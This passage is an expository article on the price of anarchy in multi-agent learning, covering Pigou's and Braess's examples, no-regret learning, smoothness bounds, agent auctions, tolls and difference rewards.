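# The Price of Anarchy in Multi-Agent Learning: When Selfish Learning Rules Serve Social Welfare

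## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It is the total loss of a group whose members each pursue their own interest, divided by the lowest total loss the group could reach with perfect coordination. A ratio of 1 means that selfishness adds nothing to the group's loss, while a ratio of 2 means that it can double the loss.

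Two computer scientists proposed the ratio in 1999 with internet traffic in mind, and researchers have since applied it to road networks, auctions and the placement of shops. It also matters in multi-agent learning, the part of machine learning where several programs learn at once and affect one another's results. Programs that each learn to improve their own score can settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off, and the price of anarchy measures how much worse.

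### Games, losses and equilibria

A game consists of agents, the strategies available to each, and a rule that assigns every agent a loss for each combination of strategies. An agent can be a person, a firm or a program. A strategy is a plan for what to do, such as a choice of route to work. It may involve chance, such as taking the ring road at random on seven mornings out of ten. The loss is a number that the agent tries to make small, such as its travel time. Many papers instead use rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed and which agents try to make large.

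Social welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards, or equivalently the negative of their total loss. The social optimum is the joint choice of strategies with the highest social welfare, and self-interested agents may not reach it.

Agents are usually expected to reach a Nash equilibrium, a joint choice of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Mutual betrayal is still an equilibrium, because neither suspect can get a shorter sentence by changing strategy alone.

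The price of anarchy divides the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible total loss. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, a paper on agents that learn to reduce the ratio, use essentially this formula:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_{x^* \in X^*} \sum_i f_i(x^*)}{\min_{x \in X} \sum_i f_i(x)} \geq 1$$

Here $x$ is a joint choice of strategies, $f_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s loss under $x$, $X$ is the set of all joint choices, and $X^*$ is the set of Nash equilibria. The minimum in the denominator is over all of $X$, which includes the equilibria, so the ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if every equilibrium is optimal. The formula requires positive losses, and *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) points out that adding a constant to every loss can distort the ratio.

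In games with rewards, papers invert the ratio, dividing the optimum by the worst equilibrium, so that 1 remains the best value. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) does this for the welfare of bidders. Some papers also define a price of anarchy for a whole family of games. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), which studies facilities that choose where to locate, defines the ratio for each instance and then takes the worst value over all instances. A ratio of 4/3 for a family of road networks therefore guarantees that no network in the family has a higher ratio, which a ratio of 4/3 for a single network does not.

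### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the smallest interesting example in 1920. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph connecting game theory and machine learning, works through it with numbers.

Two roads connect a suburb to a city. The wide road takes one hour however many commuters use it. The narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of commuters who use it, so it takes a quarter of an hour if a quarter of them use it and a full hour if all of them do. There are so many commuters that no single one noticeably affects the traffic.

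If some commuters take the wide road, then $x$ is below 1, so the narrow road is faster and each of them would save time by switching to it. They stop switching only when everyone is on the narrow road, where the trip takes one hour, the same as on the wide road.

A planner who wanted the lowest average travel time would do something else. The share $x$ on the narrow road spends $x$ hours each, and the remaining share $1 - x$ spends one hour each, so the average is

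$$T(x) = x^2 + (1 - x).$$

The derivative is $2x - 1$, which is zero at $x = 1/2$. Half the commuters should take each road, and the average is then $1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4$ of an hour. The price of anarchy is $1 / (3/4) = 4/3$.

Nobody travels longer under the planner's arrangement than at the equilibrium. Half the commuters still need an hour, and the other half need thirty minutes. But every commuter on the wide road could save half an hour by switching. At an even split, this saving equals the total delay that one more car causes to the others on the narrow road. Each further switch saves the switcher less time and delays the others more, but the switcher experiences only the saving.

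Garrido-Merchán concludes from this that independently trained agents sharing such a resource will overload it by the same factor. A better optimiser will not help, because each agent has already found the choice that is best for itself. Improving the outcome requires changing the rewards or centralising the decision.

### Four drivers and a shortcut

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can leave all selfish drivers worse off. Gemp and colleagues use a version of Braess's paradox with four drivers, which is small enough to check by hand.

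Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The road from S to A takes $10n$ minutes when $n$ drivers use it, and the road from A to E takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The road from S to B also takes a fixed 45 minutes, and the road from B to E takes $10n$ minutes. When two drivers take each route, each needs $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes. A driver who switched would be the third on the other route and would need $30 + 45 = 75$ minutes, so nobody switches. The total of 260 minutes is also the lowest possible. If every driver settles on a definite route, an even split is the only kind of equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 1. There is a slightly worse equilibrium in which each driver chooses by tossing a fair coin. Either route then takes 70 minutes on average, so again nobody gains by switching, but the expected total is 280 minutes and the ratio rises to $280/260$, about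 1.08.

Now somebody builds a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver can go S–A–B–E, using both roads that take $10n$ minutes and avoiding both 45-minute roads. Suppose the drivers switch to this shortcut one by one, first a driver from the A route, then one from the B route, and so on.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Latest switcher's time, before and after | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|
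| 0 | – | 260 min |
| 1 | 65 → 50 min | 265 min |
| 2 | 75 → 60 min | 270 min |
| 3 | 75 → 70 min | 295 min |
| 4 | 85 → 80 min | 320 min |

Every switch saves time for the driver who makes it but raises the total travel time. For example, the first switcher saves 15 minutes but puts a third car on the road from B to E, which adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers already there.

All four drivers now need 80 minutes, and all four would prefer the old 65. Yet none of them leaves the shortcut. A driver who turned off at A towards E would still share the first road with the three others and would need $40 + 45 = 85$ minutes. The route through B also takes $45 + 40 = 85$ minutes. Whatever the others do, the shortcut saves at least 5 minutes, because it replaces a 45-minute road with one that takes at most 40 minutes, even with all four drivers on it. The 80-minute outcome is therefore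 the only equilibrium.

The lowest possible total is unchanged, since the drivers could ignore the new road. The price of anarchy is therefore $320/260$, or $80/65$, which is about 1.23.

Gemp and colleagues cite the 2009 closure of Broadway near Times Square as a real case in which closing a road eased traffic. The paradox also arises without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, describe a mechanical counterpart in which a weight hangs from a network of springs and strings, and cutting one taut string makes the weight rise. The string corresponds to the shortcut, and the weight's resting position corresponds to the equilibrium.

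If agents trained together do worse after they receive more actions to choose from, the training may be faulty. But as Garrido-Merchán observes, it may equally have succeeded and found the equilibrium of what is now a different game, as in Braess's paradox. Comparing the result with a central planner's on the same problem would distinguish the two cases.

### Where the ratio came from

Economists had long known that equilibria can be wasteful. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed measuring the waste with a ratio, as computer scientists already did for other kinds of loss. One existing ratio measured how far a fast approximate algorithm falls short of the exact answer because computing power is limited, and another measured the loss from not knowing the future. The new ratio measured the loss from not coordinating, and they had in mind internet users who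 send traffic without any authority to direct it.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest case has two users, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. If each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing, because the other is equally likely to be on either link. The coin tosses are therefore a Nash equilibrium. Half the time both users pick the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busier link is 3/2. It would be 1 if the users agreed to take different links, so the ratio is 3/2. Total loss is only one of several ways to measure the group's cost, and this early example uses the load on the busiest link instead of the sum of the users' delays.

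They called their measure the coordination ratio. Roughgarden and Tardos credit Papadimitriou with the name "price of anarchy", which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) use in the abstract of the journal version of *Worst-case equilibria*. Roughgarden and Tardos extended the idea to general networks with very many small users and proved that the ratio never exceeds Pigou's 4/3 when delays grow linearly with traffic.

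### The best equilibrium instead of the worst

A game can have several equilibria, and the price of anarchy uses the worst one. In the two-link example, the users are also in equilibrium when each takes a different link. Earlier research had mostly compared the best equilibrium with the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou objected that this assumes some implicit coordination that leads the agents to the best equilibrium, when they wanted to measure the loss from a lack of coordination.

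In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) call the ratio for the best equilibrium the price of stability. They consider users who build a network together and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. Suppose ten users need to connect the same two points and can use either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 10. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched to the cheap link alone would pay its full cost, also 1, so nobody gains by switching. This is an equilibrium, although the group pays ten times what it needs to. If all ten use the cheap link, each pays a tenth, and this is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, and the price of stability is 1.

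Even the best equilibrium can be wasteful. In another example from the same paper, four users can share a path that costs slightly more than 1, say 1.01, or take private paths that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. If all four share, each pays 0.2525, so the user whose private path costs 1/4 leaves. The remaining three then pay about 0.337 each, so the user whose private path costs 1/3 leaves. The last two leave in turn for the same reason, and the group ends up paying about 2.08. This is the only equilibrium, so even a coordinator who could propose any equilibrium would have to accept roughly double the optimal cost.

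The appropriate ratio depends on whether anyone can make such a proposal. Anshelevich and colleagues consider a network protocol that suggests a solution, which each user can accept or abandon. Garrido-Merchán notes that the gap between the two ratios is the loss that a designer of learning agents could recover through better equilibrium selection, without changing the rewards. That gap is zero in Pigou's example and in the four-driver network with the shortcut open, because each has only one equilibrium outcome.

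### From equilibria to learning

The price of anarchy is a property of a game, and one can compute it without knowing how the agents choose their strategies. It therefore gives no information about whether they reach an equilibrium, how long they take, or which equilibrium they reach if there are several. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note in their closing discussion that a Nash equilibrium is "not trivial to reach without coordination".

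This matters because learners may rarely reach the worst equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) discusses a game with a bad equilibrium so brittle that a standard learning method, started at random, almost surely ends at the optimal one instead. One response is an "average" price of anarchy, which accounts for random starting points. It does not remove the problem, since the same paper has an example in which a comparable gap persists under random starts.

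The agents learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the strategy changes. A gradient step moves the strategy a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learner repeats this many times. When several agents learn at the same time, each normally uses only the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own strategy.

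Suppose every commuter on Pigou's roads takes the narrow road with probability $p$, starting from the optimum, $p = 1/2$. The slope of a commuter's expected time in their own $p$ is $x - 1$, where $x$ is the share of traffic on the narrow road. At the optimum this slope is $-1/2$, so a commuter can shorten their own expected time by raising $p$. With a step size of 0.2, every commuter moves to $p = 0.6$, and the average journey grows from 45 minutes to 45.6. The next step takes them to $p = 0.68$ and nearly 47 minutes, and further steps bring the average closer to a full hour. Each step would have helped the commuter who took it if the others had kept their probabilities fixed. The slope of the average travel time is $2x - 1$, which is zero at one half, so a learner that followed it would have stayed at the optimum. The two slopes differ by $x$, the delay that a commuter adds to everybody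 else's journey.

Reinforcement learning covers the common case where an agent has no formula for its loss and cannot compute a slope directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action by a rule called its policy, and receives a reward. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. It learns from experience, typically by making actions more likely when they have led to more reward than expected. When there are several such agents, each is part of the others' environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that an agent may treat the others as part of a fixed environment only while their behavior stays fixed, and their behavior changes as they learn.

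Nothing in either kind of learning directs agents towards the social optimum. In the four-driver network, Gemp and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent takes the simulated drivers to the calculated 80-minute equilibrium. Yet in other games selfish learners reach outcomes that are good for the group, and small changes to what each agent learns from can turn a bad outcome into a good one. This raises the question of when each agent's own learning lowers the total loss.

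## Learning with fixed incentives: guarantees from low regret

In many games, agents that learn only from their own losses keep the total loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This is the best argument for leaving their incentives unchanged. The guarantee holds even if the agents never reach an equilibrium, and it covers any learning algorithm with low regret, a condition that is fairly easy to meet.

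### Regret

Suppose a commuter drives to work on 100 mornings, choosing a route afresh each day, and needs 50 minutes on average. In the same traffic, the ring road would have averaged 47 minutes if the commuter had taken it every day, and no other single route would have done better. The commuter's regret is then 3 minutes per round. In general, regret is how much better an agent would have done over past rounds with the best single fixed action. For agent $i$ over $T$ rounds it is

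$$R_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x^t) \;-\; \min_a \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(a, x^t_{-i}).$$

Here $x^t$ is the joint choice in round $t$, $a$ is a fixed action, and $x^t_{-i}$ is what everyone except agent $i$ did in that round.

An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, trace such algorithms back to the 1950s. One simple kind keeps a weight for each action, picks actions with probabilities proportional to the weights, and cuts the weights of actions that do badly. Other kinds need to know only the loss from the action the agent took. Regret per round typically falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

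Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps also has low regret if the agent's loss is a convex function of its own strategy (one whose graph is straight or bowl-shaped). In Pigou's example, each commuter's expected time is a linear function of their probability of taking the narrow road, so commuters who use gradient descent can have low regret even though it leads them all onto that road.

The test is easy to pass because it compares the agent with one fixed action, not with the best action for each morning. It also takes the other agents' past choices as given, although those agents might have reacted if this agent had behaved differently.

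### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Agents without regret need not settle into a Nash equilibrium. Blum and colleagues describe souvenir sellers who rotate every day among several good pitches and one poor one. The sellers take equal, infrequent turns at the poor pitch, and no fixed pitch would have sold more on average, so nobody has any regret. This rotation can go on forever, yet no day's arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, because the seller at the poor pitch would sell more elsewhere that day.

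What does settle down is the overall record of play, in a certain sense. If one writes down how often each joint action occurred, the record comes ever closer to meeting the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions that no agent would leave for a fixed action chosen in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}[f_i(x)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\sigma}[f_i(a, x_{-i})] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } a.$$

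*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example in which four agents each choose one of six machines, numbered 0 to 5, and an agent's loss is the number of agents on its machine. If all four choose different machines, each has a loss of 1, and this is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the agents are randomly assigned to either the three even machines or the three odd ones, with two agents on one machine and one on each of the other two. Two agents then have a loss of 2 and two have a loss of 1, so the average loss is 3/2. An agent that always used machine 0 would share it with an average of 1/2 other agents, so its expected loss would also be 3/2. No agent gains by committing to a machine in advance, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its total loss is 6, compared with 4 in the Nash equilibrium.

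It is a weak kind of stability. An agent assigned to machine 2 by the draw could infer that the odd machines are empty, move to machine 3, and incur a loss of 1. The definition excludes such gains because it covers only deviations that an agent commits to before the draw.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is false. The worst outcome of no-regret play can therefore be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium, and a bound on the price of anarchy proved for Nash equilibria might not extend to no-regret learners, depending on how it was proved.

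### The smoothness inequality

Roughgarden, whose paper had its first version in 2009, noticed that many published bounds on the price of anarchy had the same proof underneath. The proof needs one inequality. Write $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)$ for the total loss. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two joint choices $x$ and $o$,

$$\sum_i f_i(o_i, x_{-i}) \;\leq\; \lambda F(o) + \mu F(x).$$

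The left side is the sum of the losses each agent would have if it alone switched from its part of $x$ to its part of $o$. The inequality limits this sum, so it limits how much the others' behaviour in $x$ can spoil an agent's part of $o$. When $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small, agents cannot do one another much harm.

Now let $x$ be a Nash equilibrium and $o$ the social optimum, and suppose that $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ is below 1. Then

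$$
\begin{aligned}
F(x) &= \sum_i f_i(x) \\
&\leq \sum_i f_i(o_i, x_{-i}) \\
&\leq \lambda F(o) + \mu F(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of the total loss. The second holds because no agent in a Nash equilibrium gains by switching alone, and switching to $o_i$ is one of the things it could do. The third is smoothness. Subtracting $\mu F(x)$ from both sides gives $(1-\mu)F(x) \leq \lambda F(o)$, and dividing by $1-\mu$ gives

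$$F(x) \leq \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,F(o).$$

The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

These inequalities can be checked on the four drivers with the shortcut. Their total $F(x)$ is 320 minutes at the equilibrium, and the optimum $F(o)$ is 260. A driver who went back to an original route alone would need 85 minutes, so the sum in the second line is $4 \times 85 = 340$. The values $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$ fit every road network of this kind, as explained below, and with them the third line is about $433 + 107 = 540$. The inequalities hold, since $320 \leq 340 \leq 540$. The resulting bound on the ratio is 5/2, well above the true ratio of 1.23.

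The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in the second line, to rule out a gain from switching to $o_i$. That action does not depend on what the other agents are doing, and regret measures the gain from switching to a fixed action of this kind.

### The same proof for learners

Blum and colleagues had already proved bounds for no-regret agents in several families of games, with a separate proof for each family. They call the ratio for such agents the price of total anarchy. Roughgarden's proof covers every smooth game.

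Suppose that the agents play $T$ rounds. Let $d_i^t = f_i(x^t) - f_i(o_i, x^t_{-i})$ be the amount agent $i$ would have saved in round $t$ by playing its part of the optimum. Then in each round

$$F(x^t) = \sum_i f_i(o_i, x^t_{-i}) + \sum_i d_i^t \;\leq\; \lambda F(o) + \mu F(x^t) + \sum_i d_i^t.$$

This is the earlier argument with the agents' possible savings carried along. Averaging over the rounds and rearranging as before gives

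$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F(x^t) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}F(o) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_i^t\right).$$

The expression in brackets is what agent $i$ would have saved per round by always playing $o_i$. It is at most $R_i$, the saving from the *best* fixed action. The extra term is therefore at most the sum of the agents' regrets divided by $1-\mu$, and it shrinks to zero as they learn. No agent has to know the optimum, because an agent with low regret has low regret against every fixed action, including $o_i$.

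In the four-driver network, the main term is $5/2 \times 260 = 650$ minutes. If each driver still has a regret of 2 minutes per round, the extra term is at most $8/(2/3) = 12$ minutes. If regret falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound to 6 minutes.

A similar calculation covers agents that stop improving slightly too early. If every agent's loss is within 10% of the lowest it could get by switching alone, the factor rises from 5/2 to about 2.9.

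### Why linear delays give 5/2

A congestion game has finitely many agents, each of which chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route. Suppose that resource $e$ costs each of its users $a_e n + b_e$ when $n$ agents use it, with $a_e$ and $b_e$ not negative. The four-driver network is an example. Roughgarden shows that all such games are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and credits the key step to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, who observed that

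$$y(z+1) \leq \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2$$

for all whole numbers $y, z \geq 0$.

The inequality is easy to verify. For $y = 0$, the left side is zero. For $y = 1$, multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives $(z-1)(z-2) \geq 0$, which holds for every whole number $z$ because it fails only strictly between 1 and 2. For $y \geq 2$, the right side minus the left is smallest at $z = 3y/2$, where it is positive.

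Consider a resource that $z$ agents use in $x$ and $y$ agents use in $o$. When agents switch to their parts of $o$ one at a time, $y$ of them arrive at this resource, and each finds at most $z + 1$ users there, counting itself. Together they lose at most $y(a_e(z+1) + b_e)$. By the inequality, this is no more than 5/3 of the resource's total cost in $o$ plus 1/3 of its total cost in $x$. Adding up over all resources gives smoothness, and

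$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} = \frac{5/3}{2/3} = \frac{5}{2}.$$

The constant 5/2 cannot be lowered, as an example with three agents and six resources, $A_1, A_2, A_3$ and $B_1, B_2, B_3$, shows. Each agent loses, on every resource it uses, an amount equal to the number of agents using that resource. Agent 1 can use either $A_1$ and $B_1$, or $A_2$, $B_2$ and $B_3$. Agent 2 can use either $A_2$ and $B_2$, or $A_3$, $B_3$ and $B_1$. Agent 3 can use either $A_3$ and $B_3$, or $A_1$, $B_1$ and $B_2$. If all three take the short option, nobody shares a resource and each loses 2. If all three take the long option, each has one resource to itself and shares two, and loses $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. An agent that switches to its short option alone still loses $2 + 3 = 5$, because it shares one resource with one other agent and the second with two. No agent therefore gains by switching alone, even though the total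 loss is exactly 5/2 times what it would be if all three took the short option.

The bound is higher than the 4/3 that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for linear delays because their model has so many users that no single user noticeably affects traffic. Here, an agent that switches lengthens the queue it joins, which makes bad arrangements harder to leave.

Blum and colleagues obtain the same 2.5 for agents with vanishing regret, so the worst case for these learners is no worse than for agents at a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that in congestion games, for any set of permitted delay functions, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio at equilibria without randomness. The two can differ for narrower families of games. When each agent picks one of several parallel links with linear delays, the ratio is at most 4/3 if every agent chooses a link without randomizing. But Koutsoupias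 and Papadimitriou's two coin-tossing users have an expected total delay of 3 when 2 is possible, so no smoothness proof can give a bound of 4/3.

### What low regret leaves open

The guarantee applies to the agents' total loss, averaged over all rounds. Individual rounds can be much worse than the average, and one agent can bear most of the loss.

Low regret also doesn't improve on the worst case. If the four drivers always take the shortcut, they have no regret, because either of the other routes would have taken longer, but their travel time stays 23% above the optimum. Blum and colleagues note that the price of total anarchy can never be lower than the price of anarchy, since agents at a Nash equilibrium have no regret. Some learners find better equilibria than others, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee this.

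The guarantee also depends on how the group measures performance. Suppose that 100 users share 100 identical links and that the group cares about the load on the busiest link, as in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's first example. Each round, ten users share one link while the other 90 have a link each, and the roles rotate evenly. A user's average load is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. On any fixed link the user would meet 0.99 others on average, for a load of 1.99, so nobody has any regret. The users' loads total 190 against an optimum of 100, which is within the factor of 5/2. But the busiest link carries 10 units in every round when it could carry 1. Blum and colleagues prove that, with $n$ links, the ratio for the busiest link grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for learners without regret, whereas at Nash equilibria it grows only about as fast as $\log n / \log\log n$.

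### Outsiders and changing games

Some of the guarantees hold even when, as in real systems, some agents do not learn or learn badly. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, internet providers choose which cities to serve, and the providers in a city split its value equally. Welfare is the total value of the cities that have a provider. Games with rewards have an analogous smoothness inequality, which guarantees at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best possible welfare. Both parameters are 1 here, so no-regret providers reach at least half. If any number of outsiders join and behave arbitrarily, welfare is still at least half of what the learning providers could have achieved on their own. Blum and colleagues warn that outsiders can make welfare arbitrarily bad in some other games.

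Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, in *Game Couplings*, extend the idea to populations divided into groups, each with its own $\lambda$ and $\mu$. When a group's members have no regret, its total loss is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the lowest it could achieve given what the other groups do, even if those groups are hostile. This benchmark is weaker than the social optimum, because the other groups' behaviour may itself be very costly.

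The problem is harder when the game changes during play, because the best fixed action may then be a poor standard for judging an algorithm. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, customers care little about price, and 2 is the better price whatever the rival does. Halfway through, customers become more sensitive to price and 1 becomes better. Any fixed price is wrong for half the season, so an algorithm can match the best fixed price and still lose a lot of profit. In their simulations, two sellers using a standard no-regret algorithm learned the high price in the first half but failed to converge on the low price in the second.

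The remedy is to measure regret against sequences of actions that may change up to $C$ times. If $C$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an ordinary no-regret algorithm can meet this stricter standard by restarting at suitable intervals. When the simulated sellers used an algorithm that meets the standard, they converged on the right price in both halves.

For smooth games with non-negative rewards, Crippa and colleagues prove that total welfare is at least

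$$\frac{\lambda\,\beta(C)}{1+\mu}\,\text{OPT} \;-\; \frac{N}{1+\mu}\,g(T),$$

where OPT is the best possible total welfare over all rounds, $N$ is the number of agents, and $g(T)$ is a limit on each agent's total regret by the stricter standard. The factor $\beta(C)$ is the share of OPT that a planner could reach while changing each agent's action at most $C$ times. Suppose that one joint action earns everything in the first half of play and nothing in the second, and another does the reverse. Then $\beta$ is 1/2 without changes and 1 with a single change, so the stricter standard doubles the guarantee. When the game never changes, the stricter standard leaves the worst case as it was.

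### Auctions among AI agents

A recent application is *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), which studies markets where AI agents bid to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt, and collects a reward for the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering. An agent that bid its full value would make no profit, so agents bid less. Welfare falls when the agent with the highest value for a prompt bids so low that another agent wins.

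A smoothness argument shows that any equilibrium achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. Trivedi and colleagues show that competition among high-value agents raises this guarantee. If at least two agents always value the prompt at a share $\alpha$ or more of the expected highest value, the guarantee becomes $1 - 1/e + \alpha/e$, which is 82% when $\alpha$ is one half. If the agents' values are statistically independent, an existing result guarantees $1 - 1/e^2$, or about 86.5%, and Trivedi and colleagues prove that this guarantee weakens gradually as the values become dependent.

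They also simulated auctions among 110 language models on more than 30,000 prompts. The market reached 99.2% of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium, and 98.8% at an approximate equilibrium they selected for low welfare. Sending every prompt to the single best model would have reached 78.1%. They could prove only that this market would reach at least 79.9%, so a worst-case bound can be a very pessimistic forecast, which strengthens the case for leaving incentives alone. The market lost more welfare when there was less competition. With one strong general model and three weaker specialised ones, it lost 5.1% at the low-welfare equilibrium, while a similar group with two general models lost 0.8%.

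The models in the data are small by current standards. A more serious limitation is that the simulated bidders were already at or near an equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues point out that their bounds do not cover agents still learning to bid, which could do considerably worse or better.

### When the guarantee fails

As with the ratio itself, the total loss must be positive at the optimum. If the lowest possible total were −10, a bound of 5/2 times that would require a total of at most −25, which is impossible. The agents must also measure their losses in comparable units. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) observe in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that rescaling one agent's payoffs can change the smoothness parameters without changing anybody's behaviour.

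The theorem assumes that the agents' regret vanishes and that they play the same game repeatedly, with each round starting afresh. In a Markov game, actions affect later states, so replaying the record with one agent switched to a fixed action no longer shows what would have happened.

Finally, the game must be smooth with useful values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Some games are not smooth for any finite values. In Roughgarden's example, agents build links to form a network, and everyone's loss is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one agent alone switches to its part of a good network, the resulting network can be disconnected, so the left side of the inequality can be infinite while the right side is finite. Researchers have bounded the price of anarchy in such games by other means, but those proofs do not automatically apply to learners.

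Other games are smooth, but only with parameters too large to give a useful guarantee. Pigou's roads are an example if the narrow road takes $x^d$ hours instead of $x$, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows down sharply. Selfish commuters still all take the narrow road and need an hour. With $d = 10$, a planner could cut the average trip to 17 minutes by keeping about a fifth of them on the wide road, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. With $d = 100$, keeping fewer than one in twenty on the wide road cuts the average to little more than 3 minutes, and the price of anarchy is 18. It grows without limit as $d$ increases. Yet a commuter who takes the narrow road every morning has no regret, because the wide road would never have been faster.

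## Rewards designed so that an agent's gain is the group's gain

Better learning does not help the commuters on Pigou's roads, but a designer can change the rewards they learn from. If an agent's reward rises exactly when the group does better, any change that benefits the agent also benefits the group.

### A toll equal to the harm

A toll is the simplest device of this kind. On Pigou's original narrow road, the trip takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the commuters use it, and one more commuter delays the others by $x$ hours in total. If everyone on this road pays a toll worth $x$ hours, the trip costs them $2x$. Commuters then switch to the narrow road only until $2x = 1$. Half of them take each road, which is the optimum, and the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1. For commuters who learn by gradient descent, the toll changes the slope they follow from $x - 1$ to $2x - 1$, which is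 the slope of the average travel time.

The same method works on the steeper versions of the road, where the trip takes $x^d$ hours. The harm to others is then $d\,x^d$, and commuters settle where $(d+1)x^d = 1$, which is also where the average travel time is lowest.

These ratios count travel time only. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) stress in *When Smoothness is Not Enough* that tolls change the costs users experience but not the system cost by which an operator judges the result. With the toll, commuters on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the wide road still drive for an hour. Everyone therefore bears a cost of one hour, as before. The whole gain, a quarter of an hour per commuter on average, is in the toll revenue. Commuters benefit only if somebody returns the money to them in shares that do not depend on the road they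 chose.

### The difference reward

A toll adds a charge to an agent's existing loss, but when the agents are programs, a designer can replace the reward altogether. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two NASA researchers, made the choice of rewards the central problem of a programme they called Collective Intelligence. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they ask how to choose rewards for a large number of reinforcement learners so that a group objective rises, without modelling the whole system in detail.

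Their main answer is now usually called the difference reward. Let $G(x)$ be the group objective, a number that the designer wants to make large, such as social welfare. Agent $i$ receives

$$D_i(x) = G(x) - G(c_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $c_i$ is a fixed default action or the agent's absence. The reward is therefore the agent's contribution to the group, given what the others do. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

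The key property takes two lines to prove. Suppose that agent $i$ alone changes its action from $x_i$ to $x_i'$. The second term of $D_i$ does not contain agent $i$'s action, so it is the same before and after the change and cancels:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - D_i(x_i, x_{-i}) &= \big[G(x_i', x_{-i}) - G(c_i, x_{-i})\big] - \big[G(x_i, x_{-i}) - G(c_i, x_{-i})\big] \\
&= G(x_i', x_{-i}) - G(x_i, x_{-i}).
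\end{aligned}
$$

The agent gains exactly what the group gains.

This is enough to undo Braess's paradox for the four drivers. Let $G$ be the negative of their total travel time. Each driver's designed loss is then the total for all four minus what the total for the other three would be if that driver stayed home. All four start on the shortcut, and they leave it one at a time.

| Move | Driver's travel time | Driver's designed loss | Total for all four |
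|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to A route | 80 → 85 min | 140 → 115 | 320 → 295 min |
| Shortcut to B route | 70 → 75 min | 120 → 95 | 295 → 270 min |
| Shortcut to A route | 60 → 75 min | 100 → 95 | 270 → 265 min |
| Shortcut to B route | 50 → 65 min | 80 → 75 | 265 → 260 min |

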